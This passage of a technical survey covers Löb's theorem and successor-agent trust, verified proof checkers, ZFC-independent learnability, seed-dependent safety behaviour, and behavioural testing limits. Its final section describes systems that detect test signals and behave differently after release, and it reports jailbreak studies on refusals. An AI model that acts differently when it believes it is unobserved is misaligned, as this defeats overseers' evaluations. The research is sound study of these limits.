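Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss two ways to make the sequence of successors endless. In one, due to Herreshoff, each theory conditionally endorses the next. In simplified form, let C(n) be the statement that none of the first n strings of symbols is a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. Let Wₙ be PA with the added axioms that if C(n) holds, then whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true. If ZFC is consistent, Wₙ can verify C(n) by calculation, so an agent that reasons in Wₙ can approve a successor that reasons in Wₙ₊₁, and there is no last theory. One can also prove that if ZFC is consistent, so is every Wₙ.

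The cost is that every Wₙ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which we are assuming is false.

1. Let Uₙ be Wₙ with the added axiom that ZFC is consistent.
2. Uₙ proves C(n), so it proves that the theorems of Wₙ₊₁ are true. Since it has the consistency of ZFC as an axiom, it concludes that Wₙ₊₁ does not refute that axiom. So Uₙ proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent.
3. Let V be PA with the added axiom "some Uₙ is consistent". Within V, take such a Uₙ. By line 2 it proves that Uₙ₊₁ is consistent, so it proves V's added axiom. Since Uₙ is consistent and proves everything V does, V is consistent.
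4. V therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem V is inconsistent.
5. PA thus proves that no Uₙ is consistent. So each Wₙ refutes the consistency of ZFC.

This does not undermine proofs of "never" properties of a fixed program, because any such property that a consistent theory proves is true, even if the theory has false axioms. But a consistent theory with false axioms can prove response properties that are false. For example, an agent that reasons in W₀ could approve the program Q, which answers requests only when it finds a contradiction in ZFC, because W₀ proves that Q will find one.

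The other proposal, due to Benja Fallenstein, adds to PA a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. For every formula A, the new theory has this axiom:

If κ > 0 and this theory proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. When κ is 0, they hold trivially. If they are all true when κ is n, then so is everything the theory proves. So if the theory proves A(κ), then A(n) is true, which is what the axioms require when κ is n + 1.

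Now suppose the agent acts only if it proves that no harm will occur in the next κ steps, and its successor follows the same rule in the same theory. From the successor's proof, the agent can conclude that no harm will occur in the κ − 1 steps after the handover. If the handover itself is also safe, this covers all κ steps, so the agent can approve the successor. The successor can approve another in the same way.

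However, the agent can never prove that κ is above zero. If it could, the axiom for "0 = 1" would give a proof of the theory's own consistency. So the agent can't conclude from "no harm in the next κ steps" that even the next step is safe. From outside the theory, we can see that the axioms are true for every value of κ, so a proof of "no harm in the next κ steps" shows that no harm ever occurs. The theory supports an endless sequence of replacements, but showing that the sequence is safe requires a stronger theory.

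### Proof checkers that verify proof checkers

In practice, people verify a proof checker's logic in a stronger theory. John Harrison's *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006) concerns a proof assistant whose kernel, the program every proof must pass through, has about 400 lines of code. An error in the kernel could allow a false theorem. Harrison used HOL Light itself to verify a detailed but imperfect description of the kernel that left out its mechanism for definitions. Because of Gödel's theorem, he could not prove the whole logic sound without further axioms, so he gave two proofs. One covers the logic without its axiom that an infinite set exists, and the other covers the full logic but assumes that an additional, very large set exists.

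*Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of verification to a working version of HOL Light and its machine code. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) verifies a checker for the core of Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015) implemented the step from "A is provable" to A, which the agent lacks.

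| Work | What the researchers proved | Where they proved it | What they assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harrison | The described kernel derives only true statements | HOL Light | A very large set, or else no axiom of infinity in the verified logic |
| Abrahamsson and colleagues | Every theorem the running program accepts is true in the standard interpretation of its logic | HOL4, a related proof assistant | A universe of sets large enough to interpret the logic |
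| Fallenstein and Kumar | If the logic proves A, then A holds | HOL4 | A large cardinal, which is an infinite size too large for the ordinary axioms to prove that it exists |
| Sozeau and colleagues | The checker accepts only correct proofs by the rules of Coq's core | Coq | Every computation in Coq's logic terminates |

Sozeau and colleagues could not simply have proved their assumption inside Coq, because the assumption implies that Coq's logic is consistent. Work on Lean, another proof assistant, was less advanced when Mario Carneiro described it in *Lean4Lean* (2024). He had written a complete checker for Lean in Lean. It could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and ran 20% to 50% slower than the original checker, but the proof that it follows Lean's rules was still in progress.

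An inconsistent logic could also "prove" that its own kernel is sound, so these results are not independent evidence that the logics are consistent. They do help rule out programming mistakes, because an attempt to prove that faulty code follows the rules will usually fail where the code is wrong.

They also justify the agent's step when the successor uses a weaker theory. An agent that assumes a large cardinal exists could use Fallenstein and Kumar's result to approve a successor that reasons in HOL without that assumption. To allow further replacements, Fallenstein and Kumar adapt the idea behind κ to higher-order logic and assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which someone still has to accept.

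### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

Since the derivation needs D1, D2 and D3, Löb's theorem may not hold in a logic that lacks one of them. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) applies this idea to logics of knowledge and belief, in which □A means that an agent knows or believes A.

In the most common logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and an agent who does not know something knows that they do not know it. Together these two axioms imply D3, the principle that an agent who knows something knows that they know it. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies, and the agent knows every statement, including false ones. Common logics of belief have a similar problem, because they assume that the agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach proposes two logics without D3. In one of them, an agent believes something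 only if it seems possible to them that they know it.

Dropping D3 does not make these logics safe, because they still have D1 and the axiom that knowledge is true. Let M be the sentence "the agent does not know M".

1. Suppose the agent knows M. Then M is true, so the agent does not know M, which is a contradiction.
2. So the agent does not know M.
3. This is what M states, so M is proved.
4. By D1, the agent knows M, which contradicts line 2.

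This argument is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It uses neither D2 nor D3. Ahrenbach's proofs that the logics avoid Löb's theorem use diagrams of possible situations and do not include a sentence like M. However, the paper argues that a logic for human-like agents must allow such sentences.

The belief operator has no axiom that beliefs are true, so this argument does not refute it. But for the same reason, it does not let the agent infer "b is safe" from "my successor believes that b is safe". If the successor acts on proofs in an ordinary theory, the agent cannot drop D3, because D3 is a fact about those proofs.

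### Probabilities instead of proofs

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. One reason is that D2 fails if □A means "A has a probability of at least 90%". If A and A → B each have a probability of 90%, the probability of B can be as low as 80%.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a theorem prover finds more proofs. If the probabilities are treated as prices for bets, the algorithm ensures that no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

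As a result, for any computable function f, the algorithm's probability on day n that PA has no contradiction with a proof of at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. But its probability that PA has no contradiction at all approaches a limit below 1, because PA cannot prove its own consistency. The algorithm also trusts its later probabilities. If it supposes today that it will assign a statement a probability above 70% on some later day, it gives the statement a probability of at least about 70% today.

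An agent could use the second result to rely on a successor that runs the same algorithm for longer, accepting "b is safe" with roughly the probability that the successor assigns to it. However, the result holds only in the limit. The probabilities can be badly wrong for any finite number of days, and the result gives no date after which they are reliable. Small risks also accumulate. If each of 100 replacements independently has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful successor, the chance that none does is about 37%.

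*Logical Induction* is about beliefs, whereas Demski and colleagues study whether an agent would want to modify itself. Their agents maximise expected utility according to "updateless" decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. In one version, the agent chooses a policy that specifies its response to every possible observation. The researchers assume that a policy's value depends only on the behaviour it produces. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

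Demski and colleagues call this result unsatisfying, because one choice determines everything and no agent has to trust another. In a second version, the agent chooses one action at a time, and trust is harder to establish. For example, the agent might have to press a green or a red button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes it probably pressed red the first time, it will press red again.

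To prove a theorem for the second version, the researchers rule out such situations by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall, each of its actions looks at least as good as the one the agent would choose. They object that the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", so they go on to try weaker ones. Even if the assumption were justified, the theorems would not show that the successor is safe, because an agent with harmful goals can satisfy all the assumptions and keep those goals.

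### Proving consistency one instance at a time

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) claims that PA can prove its own consistency. Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that the usual formula, "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1", expresses consistency correctly. In structures with numbers beyond the ordinary ones, the formula also covers those extra numbers, which do not encode real proofs. Artemov therefore treats consistency as an infinite list of statements, with "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1" for each ordinary number n.

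A selector proof of such a list consists of a program, the selector, that takes n and constructs a proof of the nth statement, and a single proof in PA that the selector succeeds for every n. Artemov's selector uses partial definitions of truth, as Pudlák's polynomial-length proofs do. It picks a definition that covers every formula in the sequence that n encodes, then uses that definition to show that the sequence is not a derivation of 0 = 1. Grobner extends the method to ZF and related theories with a selector that finds the finitely many axioms in a derivation and then uses a proof that those axioms are consistent.

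Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, concludes that this removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI systems. Among the replies, Chow (2019), in *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, thought that results of this kind had long been known. On the same list, Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, showed that a weak theory of arithmetic can prove something very similar even about inconsistent theories.

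1. Let X be any theory that includes basic arithmetic, and let n be any number.
2. If X is consistent, n does not encode an X-proof of 0 = 1, and X can verify this by calculation.
3. If X is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including "n does not encode an X-proof of 0 = 1".
4. Either way, X proves the nth statement.

This works even when X is PA with "0 = 1" as an added axiom. Artemov answered that the actual proposal requires more than the formal selector proof. According to the 2026 paper, a consistency proof also needs an ordinary mathematical argument that no derivation ends in a contradiction. This requirement excludes selectors that rely on line 3. Heck replied that Artemov's argument is just an informal proof of the same weak statement.

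Artemov concedes that formal syntax alone cannot distinguish a genuine consistency proof from a trick. The 2026 paper points out that the usual approach also needs informal judgment, to decide which formula expresses consistency. This is a fair reply to a logician, but it does not help an agent that has only the formal certificate, because the certificate can exist even if the theory is inconsistent.

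In *Properties of Selector Proofs*, Gadsby (2025) determines what these proofs achieve, without taking a side in the dispute. If each statement F(n) can be checked by calculation, then T has a selector proof of all the F(n) exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then F(n) holds for every n".

T has a selector proof that a theory U is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then U is consistent". When U is T itself, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". Gadsby notes that selector proofs are still useful for finding relative consistency results, such as Freund and Pakhomov's on slow consistency.

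The same equivalence applies to safety. Let F(n) be "the program P, which searches for a contradiction in ZFC, does not act within n steps". ZFC has a selector proof of these statements, although it cannot prove that P never acts. If an agent treated such selector proofs as enough to act on, then for "never" properties it would in effect reason in T with the added axiom that T is consistent. It could approve a successor that relies only on ordinary proofs in T. But if the successor also accepts selector proofs, the agent needs to know that whatever the enlarged theory proves safe is safe, and Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged theory too.

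Reasoning about one proof at a time justifies accepting a proof one already has. For each number n, T proves "if n encodes a proof of A, then A". If n does encode a proof of A, that proof establishes A in T, and the implication follows. If it does not, T can verify this by calculation, and the implication holds trivially. Löb's theorem rules out only the general statement about all n, which an agent needs to approve its successor's proofs in advance.

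Having a fixed checker examine each proof before the successor acts therefore avoids the obstacle, although the checker's own logic must still be sound. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling research, prefers to study a related arrangement, in which the learning algorithm has a fixed top level while the AI system beneath it becomes very powerful. The commenter suggests that this might make it easier to prove that the system has desirable properties, but thinks work on the Löbian obstacle matters for systems that improve themselves all the way to superintelligence.

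## Learning problems that set theory leaves open

Forcing can change whether the continuum hypothesis holds, but not whether a particular program ever acts. It can also change whether a learning problem has a solution, if the solution may be any mathematical function, even one that no computer could compute. *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2019) describes such a problem.

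### Estimating the maximum

The 2019 version introduces the problem through the example of a website that shows advertisements. Each advertisement appeals to a certain set of visitors. The owner wants to show the advertisement whose audience visits most often, but knows the visitors only from a sample.

In general, the task of "estimating the maximum", or EMX, involves a domain X, a family F of subsets of X, and an unknown probability distribution P on X. A learner is a function that takes m points drawn independently from P and returns a set in F. The family is EMX learnable if, for every ε and δ above zero, there are a learner and a sample size m that meet the following condition for every P.

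With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned set's probability is less than ε below the best that sets in F can achieve.

The sample size must not depend on P. The learner must also return a member of F, since otherwise it could always return all of X.

In the theorem, F consists of all finite sets of numbers from 0 to 1. P puts all its probability on a countable set of points, so some finite sets have a probability as close to 1 as we like. The learner has to include points it has never seen, because the sample alone can have a low probability. If P is spread evenly over a million points, for example, a sample of 100 contains at most 0.01% of the probability.

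This is easy if the domain can be written as a list. Suppose visitors have account numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the learner returns every number up to the highest in the sample. For any P, three visits give the learner a better than two-thirds chance of covering at least two-thirds of the probability. To see why, let q be the largest number such that the accounts from q upward have more than a third of the probability. If any of the three visits comes from account q or above, the learner misses at most a third of the probability. The chance that all three come from below q is less than (2/3)³, or about 30%.

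### Sending fewer points

Ben-David and colleagues translate EMX into a game that does not involve probability. Alice and Bob agree on a strategy in advance. Alice then receives a finite set S of points and sends some of them to Bob, who must name a finite set that contains S. If the strategy never requires Alice to send more than k points, it is a monotone compression scheme of size k.

For account numbers, Alice needs to send only one point. If S contains accounts 3 and 8, she sends 8 and Bob names the accounts from 0 to 8. The same method works for any two points in a list, because Bob recovers both by naming every point up to the later one.

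A compression scheme yields a learner that applies Bob's rule to every group of at most k points in the sample and returns a finite set containing all the results. Suppose we draw m + 1 visits and hide a random one from the learner. Bob could recover all m + 1 visits from some k of them, so the learner's set contains the hidden visit unless it is one of those k. The learner therefore misses a new visit with probability at most k/(m + 1). For k = 2 and m = 17 this is 1/9, so the chance that the set misses more than a third of the probability is at most 1/3.

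Conversely, if a learner exists, Alice can leave out at least one point. Suppose the learner needs only two visits to have a two-thirds chance of capturing more than two-thirds of the probability, and Alice receives four points. At least one of the four must lie in the learner's output for some sample of two drawn from the other three. Otherwise, if P were spread evenly over the four points, each output would contain none of them except those in its sample, and so at most half the probability. Alice leaves out one such point. Bob names the three points he receives and everything the learner returns for samples of two drawn from them.

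### How the size of the domain matters

Ben-David and colleagues prove that k points are always enough for Alice exactly when the domain is smaller than ℵₖ. A countable domain needs at most one point, a domain of size ℵ₁ needs two, and so on.

For a domain of size ℵ₁, the axiom of choice gives an ordering in which each point has only countably many points before it. Alice and Bob can therefore agree on a list, for each point, of the points before it. Alice sends the last point of S in the ordering, which we call x. The other points of S are all in x's list, and she also sends the one that comes latest in it. Bob names x and everything in its list up to the second point he received.

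One point is not enough for this domain. Suppose Bob could recover every pair from one of its two points.

1. Take a countably infinite part Y of the domain. Bob's answers to the points of Y are finite sets, so together they contain only countably many points.
2. Some point x therefore lies outside Y and outside all of these answers.
3. For any y in Y, Alice cannot send y for the pair {x, y}, because Bob's answer to y does not contain x. She must send x.
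4. Bob's answer to x therefore contains all of Y, but his answers must be finite.

A similar argument handles larger domains, even if Alice only ever has to leave out a single point. This is all that a learner guarantees, so the finite subsets of a domain are EMX learnable exactly when the domain is smaller than ℵ_ω, the smallest size above ℵ₀, ℵ₁, ℵ₂ and so on. The unit interval has 2^ℵ₀ points, as many as there are real numbers, so the condition for it is

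2^ℵ₀ < ℵ_ω.

If ZFC is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute this inequality. In structures where the continuum hypothesis holds, the unit interval has size ℵ₁, and 17 visits are enough for the two-thirds guarantee. Forcing can produce structures with more than ℵ_ω real numbers, where no sample size is enough.

The 2019 version calls this kind of learnability "undecidable", whereas Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, prefers "independent".

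### No general dimension for learnability

Ben-David and colleagues also draw a conclusion about learning theory as a whole. In PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of yes-or-no classification, the learner sees labelled examples and must find a rule almost as accurate as the best one in a given class. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is finite. This dimension is the largest number of points on which the rules in the class produce every possible pattern of labels. For example, rules that answer "yes" below some threshold have dimension 1, because no threshold gives "no" for the smaller of two numbers and "yes" for the larger.

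Ben-David and colleagues prove that if ZFC is consistent, no dimension of finite character determines which families are EMX learnable. They say that a dimension has finite character if lower bounds on it can be stated by referring only to points of the domain and members of the family. The VC dimension is an example, since three points and eight rules are enough to show that it is at least 3.

The proof uses two structures with the same real numbers, one inside the other. The larger one contains a matching between the real numbers and a set of size ℵ₁, so the continuum hypothesis holds there. The smaller one lacks this matching, and in it there are more than ℵ_ω real numbers. Statements about only points and finite sets of points have the same truth value in both structures, but EMX learnability differs between them.

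This does not rule out other kinds of characterisation. Monotone compression, for example, characterises EMX learnability for families in which any two sets lie inside a third. However, stating that a compression scheme exists requires referring to functions on the whole domain.

### Learners that no computer could run

The learner for the unit interval depends on an ordering that the axiom of choice guarantees exists but gives no description of. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, asks what happens if the learner must be Borel measurable. Borel sets are built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A function is Borel measurable if, for every Borel set of outputs, the inputs that lead to it form a Borel set. This requirement is weak, since all continuous functions and many discontinuous ones meet it.

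Hart proves that no Borel measurable learner exists for the finite subsets of the unit interval. The idea is easiest to see when Alice's strategy is continuous, meaning that small changes in the numbers she receives cause only small changes in her message. She receives several numbers in increasing order and always leaves one out. Because her strategy is continuous, she cannot suddenly switch from leaving out the third number to leaving out the fifth, so she always leaves out the same position, say the third. If the third number varies between its neighbours while the others stay fixed, Alice's message is the same for infinitely many different numbers, and Bob's finite answer cannot contain them all. A Borel measurable strategy may jump, but it is continuous on a large enough set for a similar argument to work.

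The proof uses only ZFC, so the question is settled for Borel measurable learners. Hart suggests changing the 2019 title to "EMX learning is impossible". A later proof extends the result to Lebesgue measurable learners, a wider class.

The independence theorem is still correct, because its definition of a learner allows any function. But Hart's result suggests that the independence comes from allowing learners that nobody could implement. In 2019, Ben-David and colleagues similarly traced the problem to defining learnability by the existence of a function instead of an algorithm. The advertising example also doesn't need the unit interval. Hart points out that rational numbers could label the visitors just as well, and since these can be listed, one point is enough for Alice.

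### Requiring the learner to be an algorithm

In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues began to study PAC learning in which the learner must be an algorithm and must return rules that a program can evaluate. They expected this to exclude independence results like the one for EMX. *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners* (Sterkenburg, 2022) continues their work and shows that independence still arises in another form.

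Some classes have a finite VC dimension but no computable learner that always returns a rule from the class. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the rule hᵢ answers "yes" to the number 2i, and also to 2i + 1 if program i halts when given its own number. It answers "no" to everything else. The class of these rules has VC dimension 1. Suppose it had such a learner. If every example were the number 2i with the label "yes", the learner would have to return hᵢ, since no other rule in the class answers "yes" to 2i. Evaluating hᵢ at 2i + 1 would then reveal whether program i halts. A learner can avoid this problem if it may return rules from outside the class, such as any rule with at most two "yes" answers.

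Sterkenburg proves that even this freedom is not always enough. Let the rule hₛ output "yes" on x if program x halts on its own number within s steps. Increasing s can only add "yes" outputs, so the class of these rules also has VC dimension 1.

1. Suppose an algorithm learns the class. One can then compute, for any sufficiently large group of numbers, a pattern of labels that no rule in the class produces.
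2. Kleene's recursion theorem allows us to write a group of programs that compute this pattern for their own numbers. Each program halts exactly when its own label is "yes".
3. Once s is large enough, hₛ labels these numbers with exactly that pattern, which is a contradiction.

An algorithm that may return rules from outside the class can learn the class if and only if such missing patterns can be computed. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, credit this characterisation to Sterkenburg and to *Find a witness or shatter* (2023).

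We can use the program P, which searches for a contradiction in ZFC, to construct a class whose learnability ZFC cannot settle. The class contains the rule that always answers "no". If P finds a contradiction, the class also contains every rule that has finitely many "yes" answers. If ZFC is consistent, the class contains only the first rule and is trivially learnable. But ZFC cannot prove that the class is learnable, because the proof would also show that ZFC is consistent. Matthias Caro published a construction of this kind in 2021.

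Sterkenburg also applies Poonen's argument, which derives independence from undecidability, to any notion of learnability that can be expressed as statements about whole numbers. If learnability is undecidable for a family of classes that a program can list, and ZFC proves only true statements about whole numbers, then for infinitely many of those classes, ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that the class is learnable.

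Forcing has no effect on these statements. "The VC dimension of this class is below 5" is a "never" statement, because five points and 32 rules would be enough to refute it. It is therefore true if it is consistent with ZFC. "The VC dimension of this class is finite" has a more complex form and can be false even if it is consistent with ZFC.

### A 2026 result, and what is known about robustness

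Researchers have since found independence results for several other learning problems. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026), the most recent, concerns learners that see only positive examples but are judged on all cases. Medical records, for instance, list confirmed cases of a condition but rarely establish that a patient does not have it.

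The example uses a set A of size ℵ_ω and a separate list of markers b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on. Each rule in the class accepts either a single point, or all of A together with exactly one marker. If the sample contains several different points of A and no marker, it shows that the correct rule accepts all of A, but not which marker the rule accepts. The learner must return a rule from the class, so it has to guess the marker.

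A learner that can make random choices picks one of 100 markers at random, so any particular wrong marker comes up only 1% of the time. ZFC proves that such a learner succeeds. A learner that can't make random choices must use the sample to vary its choice, and whether it can depends on how many real numbers there are.

- If there are more than ℵ_ω real numbers, each point of A can have its own. The learner splits the sample at a suitable rational number and counts the points below it. It uses the split and the count to choose a marker. The count varies between samples, so no marker comes up too often.
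- Under the generalized continuum hypothesis, which excludes any size between that of an infinite set and that of the collection of its subsets, no such learner exists. A theorem of Paul Erdős and Richard Rado provides, for each sample size, an infinite part of A on which the learner always makes the same choice for samples without repeated points. If that choice is a marker, a distribution that puts half its probability on the marker defeats the learner. If it is a single point, the learner misses almost all the positive cases.

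If the cardinality of the real numbers is very large, this class is therefore learnable, whereas the class of finite subsets of the unit interval is not. The learners may again be arbitrary functions. For domains smaller than ℵ_ω, including all countable ones, ZFC proves that three conditions on a class determine whether it is learnable in this way.

Nobody appears to have published an independence result about the safety or robustness of learned systems. The closest work, by Gourdeau and colleagues, is about computability. In robust learning, an adversary may replace each input x with any member of a set U(x), and a rule counts as wrong on x if any replacement receives the wrong label. Checking this can be impossible even when every label is easy to compute. For example, suppose a rule answers "yes" to the pair (p, t) if program p halts at exactly step t, and the adversary may change t freely.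 Deciding whether the adversary can produce a "yes" then requires solving the halting problem.

Gourdeau and colleagues construct a class that an algorithm can learn in the ordinary sense. Some function can learn this class robustly, but no algorithm can. They also show that being able to compute the robust error is neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to learn robustly.

If the adversary cannot change anything, robust learning is the same as ordinary learning. The class built from P then gives an independence result for robust learning, but we learn nothing about robustness itself from it.

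### From learnability to one trained network

A problem is learnable if some learner works for every distribution. Once a network has been trained, engineers need to know about one function, which has finitely many possible inputs if they have a fixed size and precision. Neither the EMX theorem nor the 2026 result applies to such a network.

The website's owner could likewise check one chosen advertisement without knowing whether the general problem is learnable. If the owner records 1,000 further visits, drawn independently from the same distribution, the share from the advertisement's audience will be within five percentage points of the true probability in at least 98% of such tests. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, and does not depend on the continuum hypothesis.

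Proving that a class is learnable would not establish a safety property either, because PAC learning allows a small probability of error and a property such as S forbids even one violation. A learned rule that is wrong on one input in a million can meet a strict accuracy target and still move the robot when a person is near.

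## What training data and written rules settle

Engineers often reason about a network from how they trained it, without examining the finished network. We can treat the facts they rely on, about the data, architecture, training procedure and any written rules, as axioms, and each system that fits these facts as a structure. The training axioms settle a property if every fitting system has it or every fitting system lacks it. Otherwise, they leave the property open.

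### A filter with two examples

Suppose a filter refuses every request of size θ or more and allows the rest. We do not know θ, but we have seen the filter allow a request of size 2 and refuse one of size 5. So θ must be above 2 and at most 5.

| Statement | If θ = 3 | If θ = 5 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The filter refuses size 6 | true | true | entailed |
| The filter refuses size 1 | false | false | refuted |
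| The filter refuses size 4 | true | false | open |

Machine-learning researchers call the set of rules that fit the data a version space. Here it contains every filter with θ above 2 and at most 5. The filter with θ = 3 shows that refusing 4 is consistent with the axioms, and the filter with θ = 5 shows that allowing 4 is consistent too. Further examples narrow this set only if they fall between 2 and 5, so we would learn nothing new from seeing the filter refuse a request of size 9.

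A fact about the training procedure can settle the question without more data. If training always places θ midway between the largest allowed request and the smallest refused one, then θ = 3.5 and the filter refuses 4.

In this example the correspondence with logic is exact. It is also exact for a neural network if the axioms describe the architecture, the arithmetic and the training procedure in a formal language, although the formulas would be enormous. The correspondence is less exact in the experiments below, because researchers can train only a sample of the networks that fit. They can prove that a property is open by finding two networks that differ on it, but even fifty networks that agree do not prove that it is entailed. For rules written in English, the correspondence is only an analogy, because the rules don't define a set of structures until someone decides what the words mean.

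### What a full description of training leaves open

The midpoint rule leaves only one possible filter. Axioms about a network's training also leave only one possible network if the training is deterministic and the axioms describe all of it: the data and their order, the starting weights, the update rule, the number of steps and the arithmetic. If the network's inputs also have a fixed size and precision, every property of its outputs can in principle be proved or refuted. So if a property can be neither proved nor refuted even in principle, something is missing from the axioms. Often this is the random seed, a number from which the training program derives the starting weights and the order of the data.

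In practice, stating the seed is not enough, because computers round their results and the order of additions therefore matters. In the standard 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes out as 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes out as 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated one language model's pretraining twice, with the original seed and identical starting weights, and gave all the versions the same safety training. The three versions were barely more alike in which harmful requests they refused than models from different seeds were. The axioms would therefore also have to fix the hardware, the software and the order of every addition to leave only one possible network.

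### Networks that fit equally well

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, which needs no neural network. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. Infections grow at 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

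D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies typically disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary images and about 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings. Each disagreement proves that the architecture and training data do not determine which label a trained model gives that image.

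Thirty copies of a larger classifier trained on more data disagreed less often, on about 6% of the ordinary images and 25% of those in ObjectNet. But they all started from the same pretrained network, so they had less opportunity to differ.

The researchers found similar variation in 100 versions of a language model called BERT. They pretrained the model five times, then trained each result further in 20 separate runs. The versions were about equally good at judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, but the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

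Later work has found the same in behaviour that matters for safety. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small language models further on harmless instructions, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each version fulfilled. Every combination fulfilled more than the original model did. In this sample, the seed affected the size of the increase but not its direction. In the most extreme case, the share of requests fulfilled was 73% with one seed and 82% with another, though randomness in generating the answers may explain some of this difference.

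*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that changing only the seed on ordinary benchmarks produced about twice as much variation as the error bars researchers usually quote.

Chang and colleagues separated the effect of the data from that of the seed. They trained 150 models, using 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining seeds for each dataset and two safety-training seeds for each pretrained model. Each model answered each of 3,212 prompts designed to get around its refusals 20 times. They then measured how closely the models' refusal rates matched from prompt to prompt.

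| What two models share | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but not the same run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Knowing a model's pretraining data does little to help predict which prompts it will refuse. It helps more in predicting how often the model refuses overall, since the choice of dataset accounted for about half the variation in that rate.

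Larger models may vary less from seed to seed. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then less alike. Late in training, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the smaller models' predictions never did. Chang and colleagues saw no clear trend in refusals between 150 million and one billion parameters. Neither result establishes how much refusals depend on the seed in the far larger models that companies deploy.

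### Systems that pass the same tests

Test results can also serve as axioms. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what such results settle. Two hypotheses about the norms a system follows are normatively indistinguishable if they predict the same test results with the same probabilities. The paper's main theorem has three assumptions.

- The tests cover a finite set of conversations.
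- The system may respond to signals that correlate with being in a test.
- Two hypotheses agree about every tested conversation but disagree about some others.

Under these assumptions, no test of this kind can distinguish the two hypotheses. The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the system's replies, averaged over the signals that occur in tests. Both hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the replies, so they assign the same probability to every record.

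The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption. The filters with θ = 3 and θ = 5 both pass tests at sizes 2 and 5, although neither can detect a test. Signals matter in another case, because the proof requires the hypotheses to agree only under signals that occur in tests. A system could therefore pass tests covering every possible conversation and still respond differently to exactly the same conversations after release.

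In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent must reach a goal without touching lava. All 1,000 test layouts have a bridge with guardrails, but only half of the layouts after release have the guardrails. Three different agents pass the tests. One always avoids lava, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails.

The paper also limits how much a system's behaviour can change after release. Let V be the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of responses in tests and in real use. Let I be the amount of information that the system's observations carry about which of the two it is in, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. If tests and real use are equally likely, then

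V ≤ √(2I).

If I is 0.005, no probability can change by more than ten percentage points. If the system can always recognise a test, I is about 0.69 and the bound is above 1, so it doesn't rule out any change.

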